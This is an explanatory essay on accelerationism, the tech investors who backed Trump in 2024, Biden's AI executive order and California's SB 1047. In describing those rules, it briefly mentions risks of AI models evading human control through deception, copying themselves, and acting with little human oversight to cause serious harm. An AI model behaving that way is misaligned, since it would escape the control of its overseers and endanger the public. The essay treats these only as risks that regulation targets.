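# The tech right, accelerationism and AI deregulation in the 2024 US election

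## Accelerationism, the tech right and Biden's AI order

In 2024 several prominent technology investors and founders backed Donald Trump for president, and the Republican platform promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence. Journalists came to call this loose grouping, which had no membership or common programme, the tech right. Trump won and rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

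Biden's order mattered for AI safety policy because it contained the main federal duty on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers had to tell the government what they were training and how it had performed in safety tests. Congress had passed no comparable law. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, during the election campaign, but the governor vetoed it. Some opponents of such rules drew on ideas about technological progress that had developed on Twitter two years earlier.

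### The accelerationist argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose followers want faster technological progress, above all in AI, steered by markets. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported AI safety research. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the hardware startup Extropic.

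Verdon and a co-founder who uses the pseudonym Bayeslord set out their reasoning in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and disperse it as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and Bayeslord infer that futures with more energy capture are exponentially more probable.
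2. Life is matter that does this well. Evolution favours the forms that copy themselves best, and intelligence lets an organism find resources on a much shorter timescale than evolution can.
3. Firms and states are larger organisms made up of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence.
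4. Such a system needs variety in order to adapt. Here they cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, on which the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.
5. Central control reduces variety. Planners also have incomplete information and crude models of a chaotic system, and corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it.
6. Over-regulation therefore slows progress. When a new technology appears, governments should let the free market find out what it is good for.

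The argument relies heavily on an analogy between biology and markets. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences among organisms. Something similar can hold for competing firms if "fitness" means growth in market share, but a firm can gain market share while harming people who never bought its product. The conclusion is also vague, because Verdon and Bayeslord object to over-regulation but the six steps don't help a legislator tell how much regulation is too much.

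An older problem is that nature favouring something does not make it good. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of infant death, which nature also favoured and people rightly fought. The essay adds that someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose between growth and restraint, the physical pull towards growth cannot be very strong.

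The physics also doesn't fully support the argument. England's result compares the odds of two possible end states for a system driven by an outside source of energy. Those odds depend on how much energy the system disperses on average, how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could run backwards, and how much the dispersed energy varies from one path to another. Greater average dispersal makes an end state more likely only if the other three factors are equal. The Earth would turn sunlight into heat even without life, and Mercury, which takes in roughly as much sunlight in total, has no life. Finding out which outcome is likely requires studying the chemistry and biology in detail, which the general principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

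Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast change should go, so an argument from energy capture alone gives no reason to prefer haste. If one civilisation tests a powerful AI system for two years before releasing it and another releases it at once, both can eventually capture energy on the same scale, provided they survive. If the hasty one destroys itself, it captures less.

Verdon answered objections of this kind in a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He replied to the moral objection partly with a forecast that whatever grows most will make up the future, so people can join in or be left behind. This advises people on how to end up on the winning side but leaves open whether that side deserves support. He also appealed to a duty towards the people a larger civilisation could sustain. This moral premise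 does not come from physics, and many effective altruists who share it conclude that avoiding extinction should come first.

Verdon said the market would make developers cautious about speed, because customers do not pay for unreliable products and independent auditors would emerge to certify the good ones. When Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and bad faith, Verdon answered that free speech and free information were the remedy. This answer works best where the buyer bears the harm and does little for bystanders, such as the victim of an attack planned with a model's help.

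He declined to put a probability on AI killing most of humanity, saying the future is too chaotic to calculate. That reasoning should also weaken his confidence that growth will make the future better. He worried most that a few companies and the government would control AI together, and he wanted openly available models to stay close behind the leading ones. Both founders have also denied opposing work on AI safety. The New Atlantis reported that Bayeslord called such "reliability engineering" valuable.

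### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who helped create an early web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave these ideas a far larger audience on 16 October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He kept the view of the market as an evolving intelligence but dropped most of the thermodynamics. He argued from economics that only technology can sustain growth, because population and natural resources have limits, and that central planners cannot gather the knowledge spread among buyers and sellers.

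Andreessen then argued that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting those people die by preventing the AI is "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology. His list of enemies included the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that one should hold back a technology until its safety is clear, and regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep out competitors.

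Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what had become of the lives that AI might end. The arithmetic leaves out those lives. If AI would save a million lives a year, to use invented figures, a safety rule that delayed it by six months would lead to 500,000 deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the rule would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 16,000. Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration" therefore holds only if delay makes AI almost no safer. Accelerationists tend to believe that, but the manifesto does not argue for it.

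Andreessen also disagreed with e/acc about the place of human beings. Verdon and Bayeslord said they had no particular allegiance to biological life, and thought that intelligence would have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. By the standard of the 2022 notes, civilisation might still be doing well if AI systems flourished while humanity dwindled. Andreessen wrote that machines work for us and that people would always be technology's masters, and he hoped the human population would grow to 50 billion or more.

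### The main figures before 2024

The people who later gathered around Trump did not share one view of AI risk. Andreessen was the most consistent. In June 2023 he attacked AI "doomers" in an essay of almost 7,000 words, covered in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023). He was not yet fighting the Democrats over AI. Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, listened to him and would have him as a star guest at his AI forum later that October.

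In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, announced that it would support candidates who favoured new technology and oppose those who wanted to stifle it, whatever their party.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was the furthest from the accelerationists in his views on AI. He co-founded OpenAI and had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such dangers. The signatories asked laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. A few months later Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. In the summer of 2024 he endorsed Trump and also supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

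David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, regularly discussed AI on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. In 2023 he complained on the show about political bias in ChatGPT, which he blamed on OpenAI's safety work. JD Vance was a venture capitalist before he won a Senate seat in Ohio in 2022 with the backing of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Vance was known as a critic of large technology companies but had not made AI risk one of his main issues.

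Few of them used the e/acc label. The New Atlantis listed Andreessen among those who had taken an interest in the movement, along with Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and a handful of other founders and investors. Some of them added "e/acc" to their online names and biographies. Andreessen put Beff Jezos and Bayeslord at the top of the manifesto's list of "patron saints". The magazine did not list Horowitz, Musk, Sacks or Vance, and Musk had signed the pause letter, which is hard to reconcile with the movement's aims. The movement was not especially right-wing either, and its followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

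### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two weeks after Andreessen published the manifesto. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, for the order's rules on developers. The full text is in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

The rules applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Biden gave three examples of such a risk: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies that were developing such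 models, or intended to, to report on:

- their current and planned training runs, and the physical and computer security around them;
- who owned and held the trained parameters, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model in order to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to copy itself.

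The order therefore required companies to report test results but did not itself require them to run tests. Companies did not need a licence or other government approval to train or release a model, and the order gave officials no new power to stop a release after a bad result.

Biden used a compute threshold to decide who had to report. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

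An example shows how high the line was. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

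6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is a little under two-fifths of the threshold, even though the model was one of the largest open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) of its day. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A typical startup was far below it. People who feared for startups had more reason to worry that the threshold would change, since the Commerce Department was to write its own definition and update it regularly.

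The US AI Safety Institute grew out of the same effort. The order does not name the institute, but it gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for testing and safe development. On 1 November 2023 the Biden administration announced it would set up the institute inside NIST to lead the work. The institute had no statutory power to compel companies, and because Congress had not created it, a later administration could reshape it without a congressional vote.

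Most of the order dealt with other things. Several parts concerned civil rights and the government's own use of AI:

- The Attorney General was to coordinate the enforcement of civil rights law where AI was involved, and to report on its use in sentencing, parole and policing.
- The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department guidance on software that screens tenants.
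- Federal agencies were to appoint chief AI officers and follow minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The suggested safeguards included checks for "algorithmic discrimination" and human review of adverse decisions.

Biden tied these measures to "advancing equity and civil rights". Conservatives objected to them because they saw an attempt to build progressive politics into the technology, a concern that had little to do with the speed of AI development. A promise to repeal the whole order offered something to these conservatives, who might still want the government to see safety tests of frontier models, and to accelerationists who opposed the reporting rules but had no interest in the dispute over equity.

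## How AI deregulation entered Trump's campaign

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's AI order in a speech in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it. *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023) called the speech a "meandering address". Trump said he would cancel the order on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*.

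Trump gave censorship as his reason. He claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had just admitted to using AI against Americans for their political speech, as reported in The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*. Biden's order barely dealt with that subject. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* pointed out that it called for standards and watermarks for AI-generated content but did not address social media moderation.

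The investors rallied to Trump the following summer, within about six weeks:

- 6 June 2024: Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, another investor who co-hosts *All-In*, held a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's home in San Francisco. It brought in roughly $12 million, Fox News reported.
- 3 to 6 July (estimated): Andreessen and Horowitz had dinner with Trump at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey.
- 5 July: Andreessen and Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda", their case for defending startups against government.
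- 8 July: The Republican National Committee adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order.
- 13 July: Musk endorsed Trump, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania.
- 15 July: Trump chose Vance as his running mate on the first day of the Republican convention.
- 16 July: Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast.

The date of the dinner is an estimate because Andreessen said only that it took place "10 days ago". *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) lists the shooting among its topics, so the podcast must have been recorded between 13 and 16 July.

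### The platform and the dinner

The Republican Party's platform devoted two sentences to AI, directly after a promise to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown" (Republican Party, 2024). The party said it would repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

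The party did not explain either complaint when Defense One asked. "Radical Leftwing ideas" most likely referred to the order's provisions on equity and algorithmic discrimination, which agencies had begun to carry out. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told Defense One that without such checks, agencies would not know whether their systems were making decisions based on race or sex.

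The text of Biden's order gives less support to the complaint about innovation. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group, told TIME that the order led officials to create "new, complex burdens on small businesses". Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy American Policy Ventures told Defense One that the order was mostly about gathering information, which Congress would need to write good laws later. Kaushik's description fits the rules on developers better, since they required developers to file reports but not to get permission. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected instead that Biden had claimed too much authority without Congress and had ended a bipartisan effort to pass a law.

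Republican voters were not demanding repeal of the order. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The question's wording favored caution, but an Ipsos poll the previous autumn found that over 70% in both parties supported many of the order's initiatives, including tests to make AI safe.

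The dinner at Bedminster may have put the promise in the platform. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that Trump rewrote part of the platform after the dinner. The timing makes this possible, since the dinner probably took place two to five days before the committee adopted the text. But in the podcast passages that Masnick quotes, Horowitz said only that they had "discussed" the AI proposal with Trump, and Andreessen said only that they had "confirmed" it.

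The promise to repeal was also seven months old by then. The political scientist Marjorie Hershey described the whole platform as "a series of outtakes from Trump's rally speeches" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump's dramatic reshaping of the party*. The AI plank fits her description, because both the repeal and the reference to free speech go back to Iowa. The main addition was the complaint about innovation. Andreessen and Horowitz may have suggested it, but many others could have too. TIME noted that the trade group TechNet and several think tanks had been making the same complaint since Biden issued the order. Trump had already promised the repeal before the dinner, though the dinner may have affected the plank's wording or reassured the two men that he meant it.

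### The Little Tech argument

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, supplied a theory of why regulation hurts innovation. "Little Tech" is their name for startups. The agenda mentions AI regulation only briefly, as the next target after blockchain, and the two men applied the theory to Biden's order on the podcast, which Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, covered in detail. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

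1. Established firms seek laws and regulations that startups cannot afford to comply with. This is regulatory capture.
2. Biden's AI order was a rule of this kind.
3. The order would therefore hand AI to a cartel of large companies, which Andreessen called "an OPEC of AI".

The first premise is often true, and there was some evidence for it in AI. OpenAI's leaders had pressed the government to regulate more aggressively, according to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump*. But large companies were on both sides. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the prospect of repeal. If the order had protected those companies from competition, their trade group would have had reason to defend it.

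Andreessen and Horowitz also stood to gain from some of the companies in the supposed cartel, since Andreessen sat on Meta's board and their firm had invested in OpenAI. These ties make it harder to dismiss their argument as simple self-interest, but also make them unusual spokesmen for small companies.

The second premise fails for the order as Biden wrote it. The order's main reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, and a rough calculation shows what kind of company could reach it. Suppose that an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, and that it costs $2 an hour to rent:

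10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $140 million

A company that spends $140 million on one training run can afford to write a report about it. Some startups raise that much, but computing costs are a far greater obstacle for them than the paperwork.

The premise is stronger as a forecast, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $17 million after six years. Officials could also lower the threshold or add duties to it. Both risks are reasons to review the threshold regularly or exempt small firms, but neither requires abolishing the reports.

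Members of a cartel such as OPEC try to keep prices up by agreeing to limit production. A company that reports its test results to the Commerce Department can still train as many models and charge as much as it likes, and competitors can still enter the market. To produce a cartel, the government would have to do something like license only a few firms. Biden's order didn't do this, so the argument depends on whether officials planned to do it next.

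### What officials said about mathematics

Andreessen's evidence for such a plan came from meetings at the White House. He and Horowitz said they had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, would mean restricting mathematics. Andreessen said the "verbatim" reply was that officials had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and that "we will classify any area of math" they thought was heading the wrong way.

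Horowitz told the story differently in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, a February 2026 interview with AWG. In this version, he told the official that regulating models amounted to outlawing parts of mathematics, or saying that people "can't do enough math". The official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s.

In both accounts, an official compared AI to nuclear secrets, and both men found this alarming. The accounts differ on whether the official threatened anything. Andreessen recalls the official saying "we will," which states an intention, while Horowitz recalls "we can," said in reply to his own point about what a government has the power to do. The United States did classify nuclear research, so the reply Horowitz recalls is historically accurate and reveals little about policy. Both accounts are from memory, and Horowitz gave his long after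 the meeting.

Equating AI models with mathematics is also a weak argument. All software is mathematics in the same sense, and governments regulate aircraft software without restricting mathematics itself. Biden's reporting rule applied to expensive training runs, regardless of the equations the developer used. His order did not impose secrecy, which would have been a much more serious step because it would have stopped researchers from publishing or building on one another's work.

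After the election, Andreessen made a broader claim to Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press. He said the Biden administration had wanted only a few large AI companies, which would work with the government and be protected from competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed this on Weiss's podcast, saying "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but he had heard "never anything like that". Altman was speaking about different meetings from Andreessen's, and OpenAI would clearly have benefited from such a plan. But he also criticized Biden's team, calling it "not that effective".

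When the interview resurfaced in 2026, Sacks called Andreessen's account "True" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. Sacks had not served in Biden's administration, and where its staff later worked does not show what they said in those meetings.

### Tax, crypto and access

AI was one of three policy complaints on the endorsement podcast. Andreessen said the "final straw" was a Treasury proposal to tax people worth more than $100 million at 25% on unrealised capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets they have not sold. He worried about startup founders. If investors value a company at $1 billion, a founder who owns a fifth of it has $200 million on paper but perhaps very little cash, and would have to sell shares to pay the $50 million tax.

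The Treasury had anticipated part of this problem. Under its proposal, people whose wealth was mostly in assets they could not easily sell could delay the tax on those assets in return for a later charge. Congress would also have had to pass the tax. Andreessen nonetheless said it would destroy venture capital, and that prospect would worry a venture capitalist more directly than a reporting rule for giant AI models.

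Crypto mattered at least as much. Horowitz described the firm as the world's largest investor in blockchain companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was pursuing crypto firms case by case, and Andreessen called this "a brutal assault on a nascent industry". Horowitz said they had asked at least six times to meet the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, without success.

Masnick argues in Techdirt that the two men's real motive was access. They had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but complained that they could not get a meeting with Biden himself. Trump had dinner with them for three hours. Being ignored clearly annoyed them, but their policy complaints may still have been sincere, since people usually want access in order to change policy.

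Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) lists further grievances among others in Silicon Valley: Biden's quarrel with Musk, antitrust lawsuits, the removal of posts as misinformation and resentment of criticism over "wokeness". It also reports that Biden's AI order involved a lot of collaboration with the industry.

AI was therefore a motive for Andreessen and Horowitz, but probably not enough on its own. Horowitz put more weight on it than Andreessen did. He said trying to "stop the future before it happens", as he thought Europe had done, was "probably the most concerning thing for me".

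### The money

Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings show that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not give them to a candidate. Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley's Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024) reported the donations, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) identified the super PAC as Right for America. By December, Andreessen's gifts to pro-Trump super PACs had reached at least $4.5 million, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

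| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | America PAC, his own pro-Trump super PAC | about $240 million |
| Andreessen | Pro-Trump super PACs | at least $4.5 million |
| Andreessen | Trump's campaign and the Republican Party | $844,600 |
| Horowitz | Right for America | $2.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz (the firm) | Fairshake, a nonpartisan crypto super PAC | $44 million by July 2024 |

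Sacks mattered mainly as a fundraiser. Guests at the June event gave the $12 million, and Trump was struck by it. He told the podcaster Logan Paul that the "tech guys" had given him a lot of money and had "never been into doing that", according to TIME.

Musk spent far more than anyone else, but his spending is poor evidence that he wanted to deregulate AI, because he had supported a pause and SB 1047.

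Andreessen and Horowitz's spending to help Trump was modest for a presidential race. Isaac and Laura Perlmutter, the largest backers of Right for America, had given it $25 million by October. Judged by their spending, crypto was a much higher priority for the two partners than AI. Their firm gave Fairshake, which judged candidates on their crypto positions, several times what the two men spent on Trump. Fortune (2024) reported in July that each had given more than $24 million in the election cycle, personally or through the firm. If they shared the Fairshake money equally, it made up $22 million of each man's total.

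### What Trump and Vance wanted

Trump was less enthusiastic about AI than his new supporters. Horowitz recalled him saying at the dinner that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because the world would be very bad if China won, a view Horowitz called "insightful". On this account, Trump wanted faster AI because a rival might get there first, rather than because he shared the accelerationists' belief that it is good. Someone with Trump's view could well support safety rules that did not help China.

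Horowitz then argued that governments should regulate problems when they appear. He compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that does 500 miles an hour. Waiting worked for cars because each crash harmed a limited number of people and regulators could learn from it. Waiting is much riskier if the first serious accident could be a pandemic. Biden's reporting rule was also closer to asking a manufacturer for crash-test results than to outlawing cars.

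Vance made the Little Tech argument at a Senate hearing in July, shortly before Trump chose him as his running mate. He accepted that some uses of AI were harmful, but he worried about "preemptive overregulation attempts that would frankly entrench the tech incumbents", Fortune reported. He also supported open-weight models, and Semafor noted that he disliked Google's Gemini, which critics had accused of giving "woke" answers.

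Vance's suspicion of large companies also led him to praise Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for taking on the biggest technology firms. Andreessen and Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda criticizes regulators for blocking those firms from buying startups, and a sale to a large company is one of the main ways venture capitalists get paid. Vance agreed with the two investors that AI rules protected incumbents, but they disagreed about how far the government should restrain incumbents by other means.

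The investors had a clearer influence on Vance's selection than on the AI plank. The Independent reported that Vance attended the June fundraiser. At a dinner in Sacks's home that month, hosts of *All-In* urged Trump to pick Vance, according to a New York Times account cited by Semafor. The Times suggested that Trump might also have hoped to win back Peter Thiel, Vance's former employer and patron. The choice brought in no money from Thiel, who sat out the 2024 cycle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC* (2026).

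The platform did not set out a policy to replace Biden's order, but some of Trump's allies were working on one. On 16 July The Washington Post reported that they had drafted an executive order that would start "Manhattan Projects" for military AI and immediately review burdensome regulations. It would also set up industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The draft was not a campaign document, and the campaign itself offered little detail. Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, saying that AI would need twice the country's electricity supply.

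### Investors who backed Harris

Silicon Valley was divided over Trump, as Fortune (2024) reported in late July. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a former colleague of Musk and Sacks at PayPal, argued publicly against Sacks that Biden had the better economic record. After Biden left the race on 21 July and Vice President Kamala Harris replaced him as the Democratic candidate, other investors organised as VCs for Kamala.

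These investors were backing someone closely associated with Biden's AI order. Harris had presented it to an international summit in London in November 2023, where she argued that the government could protect the public and advance innovation at the same time. She also placed more emphasis than many safety researchers did on present harms, such as an elderly patient being dropped from a health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

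In October, three months after endorsing Trump, Horowitz told his staff in a memo that he and his wife, Felicia, would make a "significant" donation to Harris's campaign. According to Fortune (2024), he explained that they had known Harris for years and that she had been "a great friend to both of us". LittleSis, a database of political and business connections, lists a $2.5 million gift from Horowitz to Black PAC, which supports Democrats. He gave the same amount to Right for America.

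## The fight over California's SB 1047

While Andreessen and Horowitz were moving towards Trump, their firm was fighting an AI safety bill in California, where Democrats controlled the legislature. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. He drew heavily on Biden's AI order, but his bill was much stricter. It would have required developers to run safety tests, not just report the results, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

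### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became responsible for the result as a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation.

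Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to stop the training promptly and shut down every copy it controlled;
- write and follow a safety protocol that explained how it would test the model and when it would shut it down, and publish a copy with sensitive parts removed.

Before releasing the model, it had to:

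- assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place;
- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.

It also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state's Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers could not punish employees or contractors who took safety concerns to the state. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

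The bill defined critical harm as one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

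The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would not have broken the law if its model repeated a textbook's account of how nerve agents work.

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching the safety duties, although an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

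### The August amendments

Wiener weakened the bill on 15 August, as it left an Assembly committee. The Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described several of the changes.

| Subject | Earlier bill | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Developers submit safety measures to a new Frontier Model Division | Developers submit them to the Attorney General |
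| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or theft, or when there is an imminent threat to public safety |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care mattered most if something went wrong. Reasonable care concerns how a developer behaved rather than how confident it can be that its model is safe, so a developer whose model contributed to a disaster could still win in court by showing that it had been careful. The bill required judges to consider, among other things, how the developer's precautions compared with those of its rivals. Critics still thought the standard too demanding, while supporters replied that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law.

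After the amendments, the final bill still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred, since the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply. It also still provided for a new body, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve regulations written by an existing agency.

Some opponents had warned that developers could go to jail. This had a narrow basis in the earlier text, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so executives risked prosecution if they knowingly misled the state, but not if they made an honest mistake about a model's safety. The final bill had no criminal penalties, so the warning was wrong after 15 August.

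### The arguments over the bill

Opponents said the bill would hurt startups. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said it "would have stifled AI innovation". Supporters pointed to the $100 million threshold, which few startups could reach. Unlike Biden's threshold, the dollar figure also accounted for falling computing prices. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $50 million, a model trained with that many operations would no longer have met SB 1047's cost test.

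The $10 million figure also makes the fine-tuning rule look stricter than it was. Performing 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million, at roughly $140 million per 10^26 operations, so a company that spent less on fine-tuning would not have become the developer of a new covered model.

Startups could still suffer indirectly, because many build on models that larger companies give away. Meta, the largest American company that does this, said it was worried about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI.

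One complaint was that no company can switch off a model that other people have already downloaded. The final bill did not require companies to shut down downloaded copies, because its definition of a full shutdown covered only training and copies "controlled by a developer".

The rules on modified copies were a bigger problem for Meta. A developer had to take reasonable care that altered copies of its model would not cause critical harm, and its tests had to account for people removing the safeguards. Removing them from an open-weight model can be cheap, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is released. If a future model could give real help with a biological weapon, its developer might have been unable to release the weights legally.

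Many supporters would have welcomed that result. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular with developers. In 2024 the dispute was mostly about future models, since even Llama 3.1 405B fell well short of the threshold. The bill's wording was also unclear. Read literally, it made the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out most hobbyists' versions.

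Other critics wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, proposed more investment in security testing and rules against deepfake pornography. Rules on use work well for users such as banks and hospitals, which can be expected to obey them, but they do much less to stop someone planning a biological attack, who is already breaking the law. Only the developer can test a model for that danger before anyone else has access to it.

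OpenAI and others argued that Congress should set the rules, partly because the risks concerned national security. The bill applied to any AI company doing business in California, so one state would in effect have been regulating a national industry. But Congress had passed nothing comparable, and Republicans promised in their platform to repeal the existing federal reporting rule. The bill also would not have applied where it conflicted with federal law.

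### Who supported it

The division followed neither party nor support for Trump.

| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's backers | Musk | Andreessen and Horowitz's firm |
| Democrats | Wiener and most Democrats in the legislature | Nancy Pelosi and eight other House members |
| AI companies | Anthropic, cautiously, after the amendments | Meta, OpenAI |
| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun |

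Musk wrote on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. He had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier, and his company xAI was training large models that the bill might have covered. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill.

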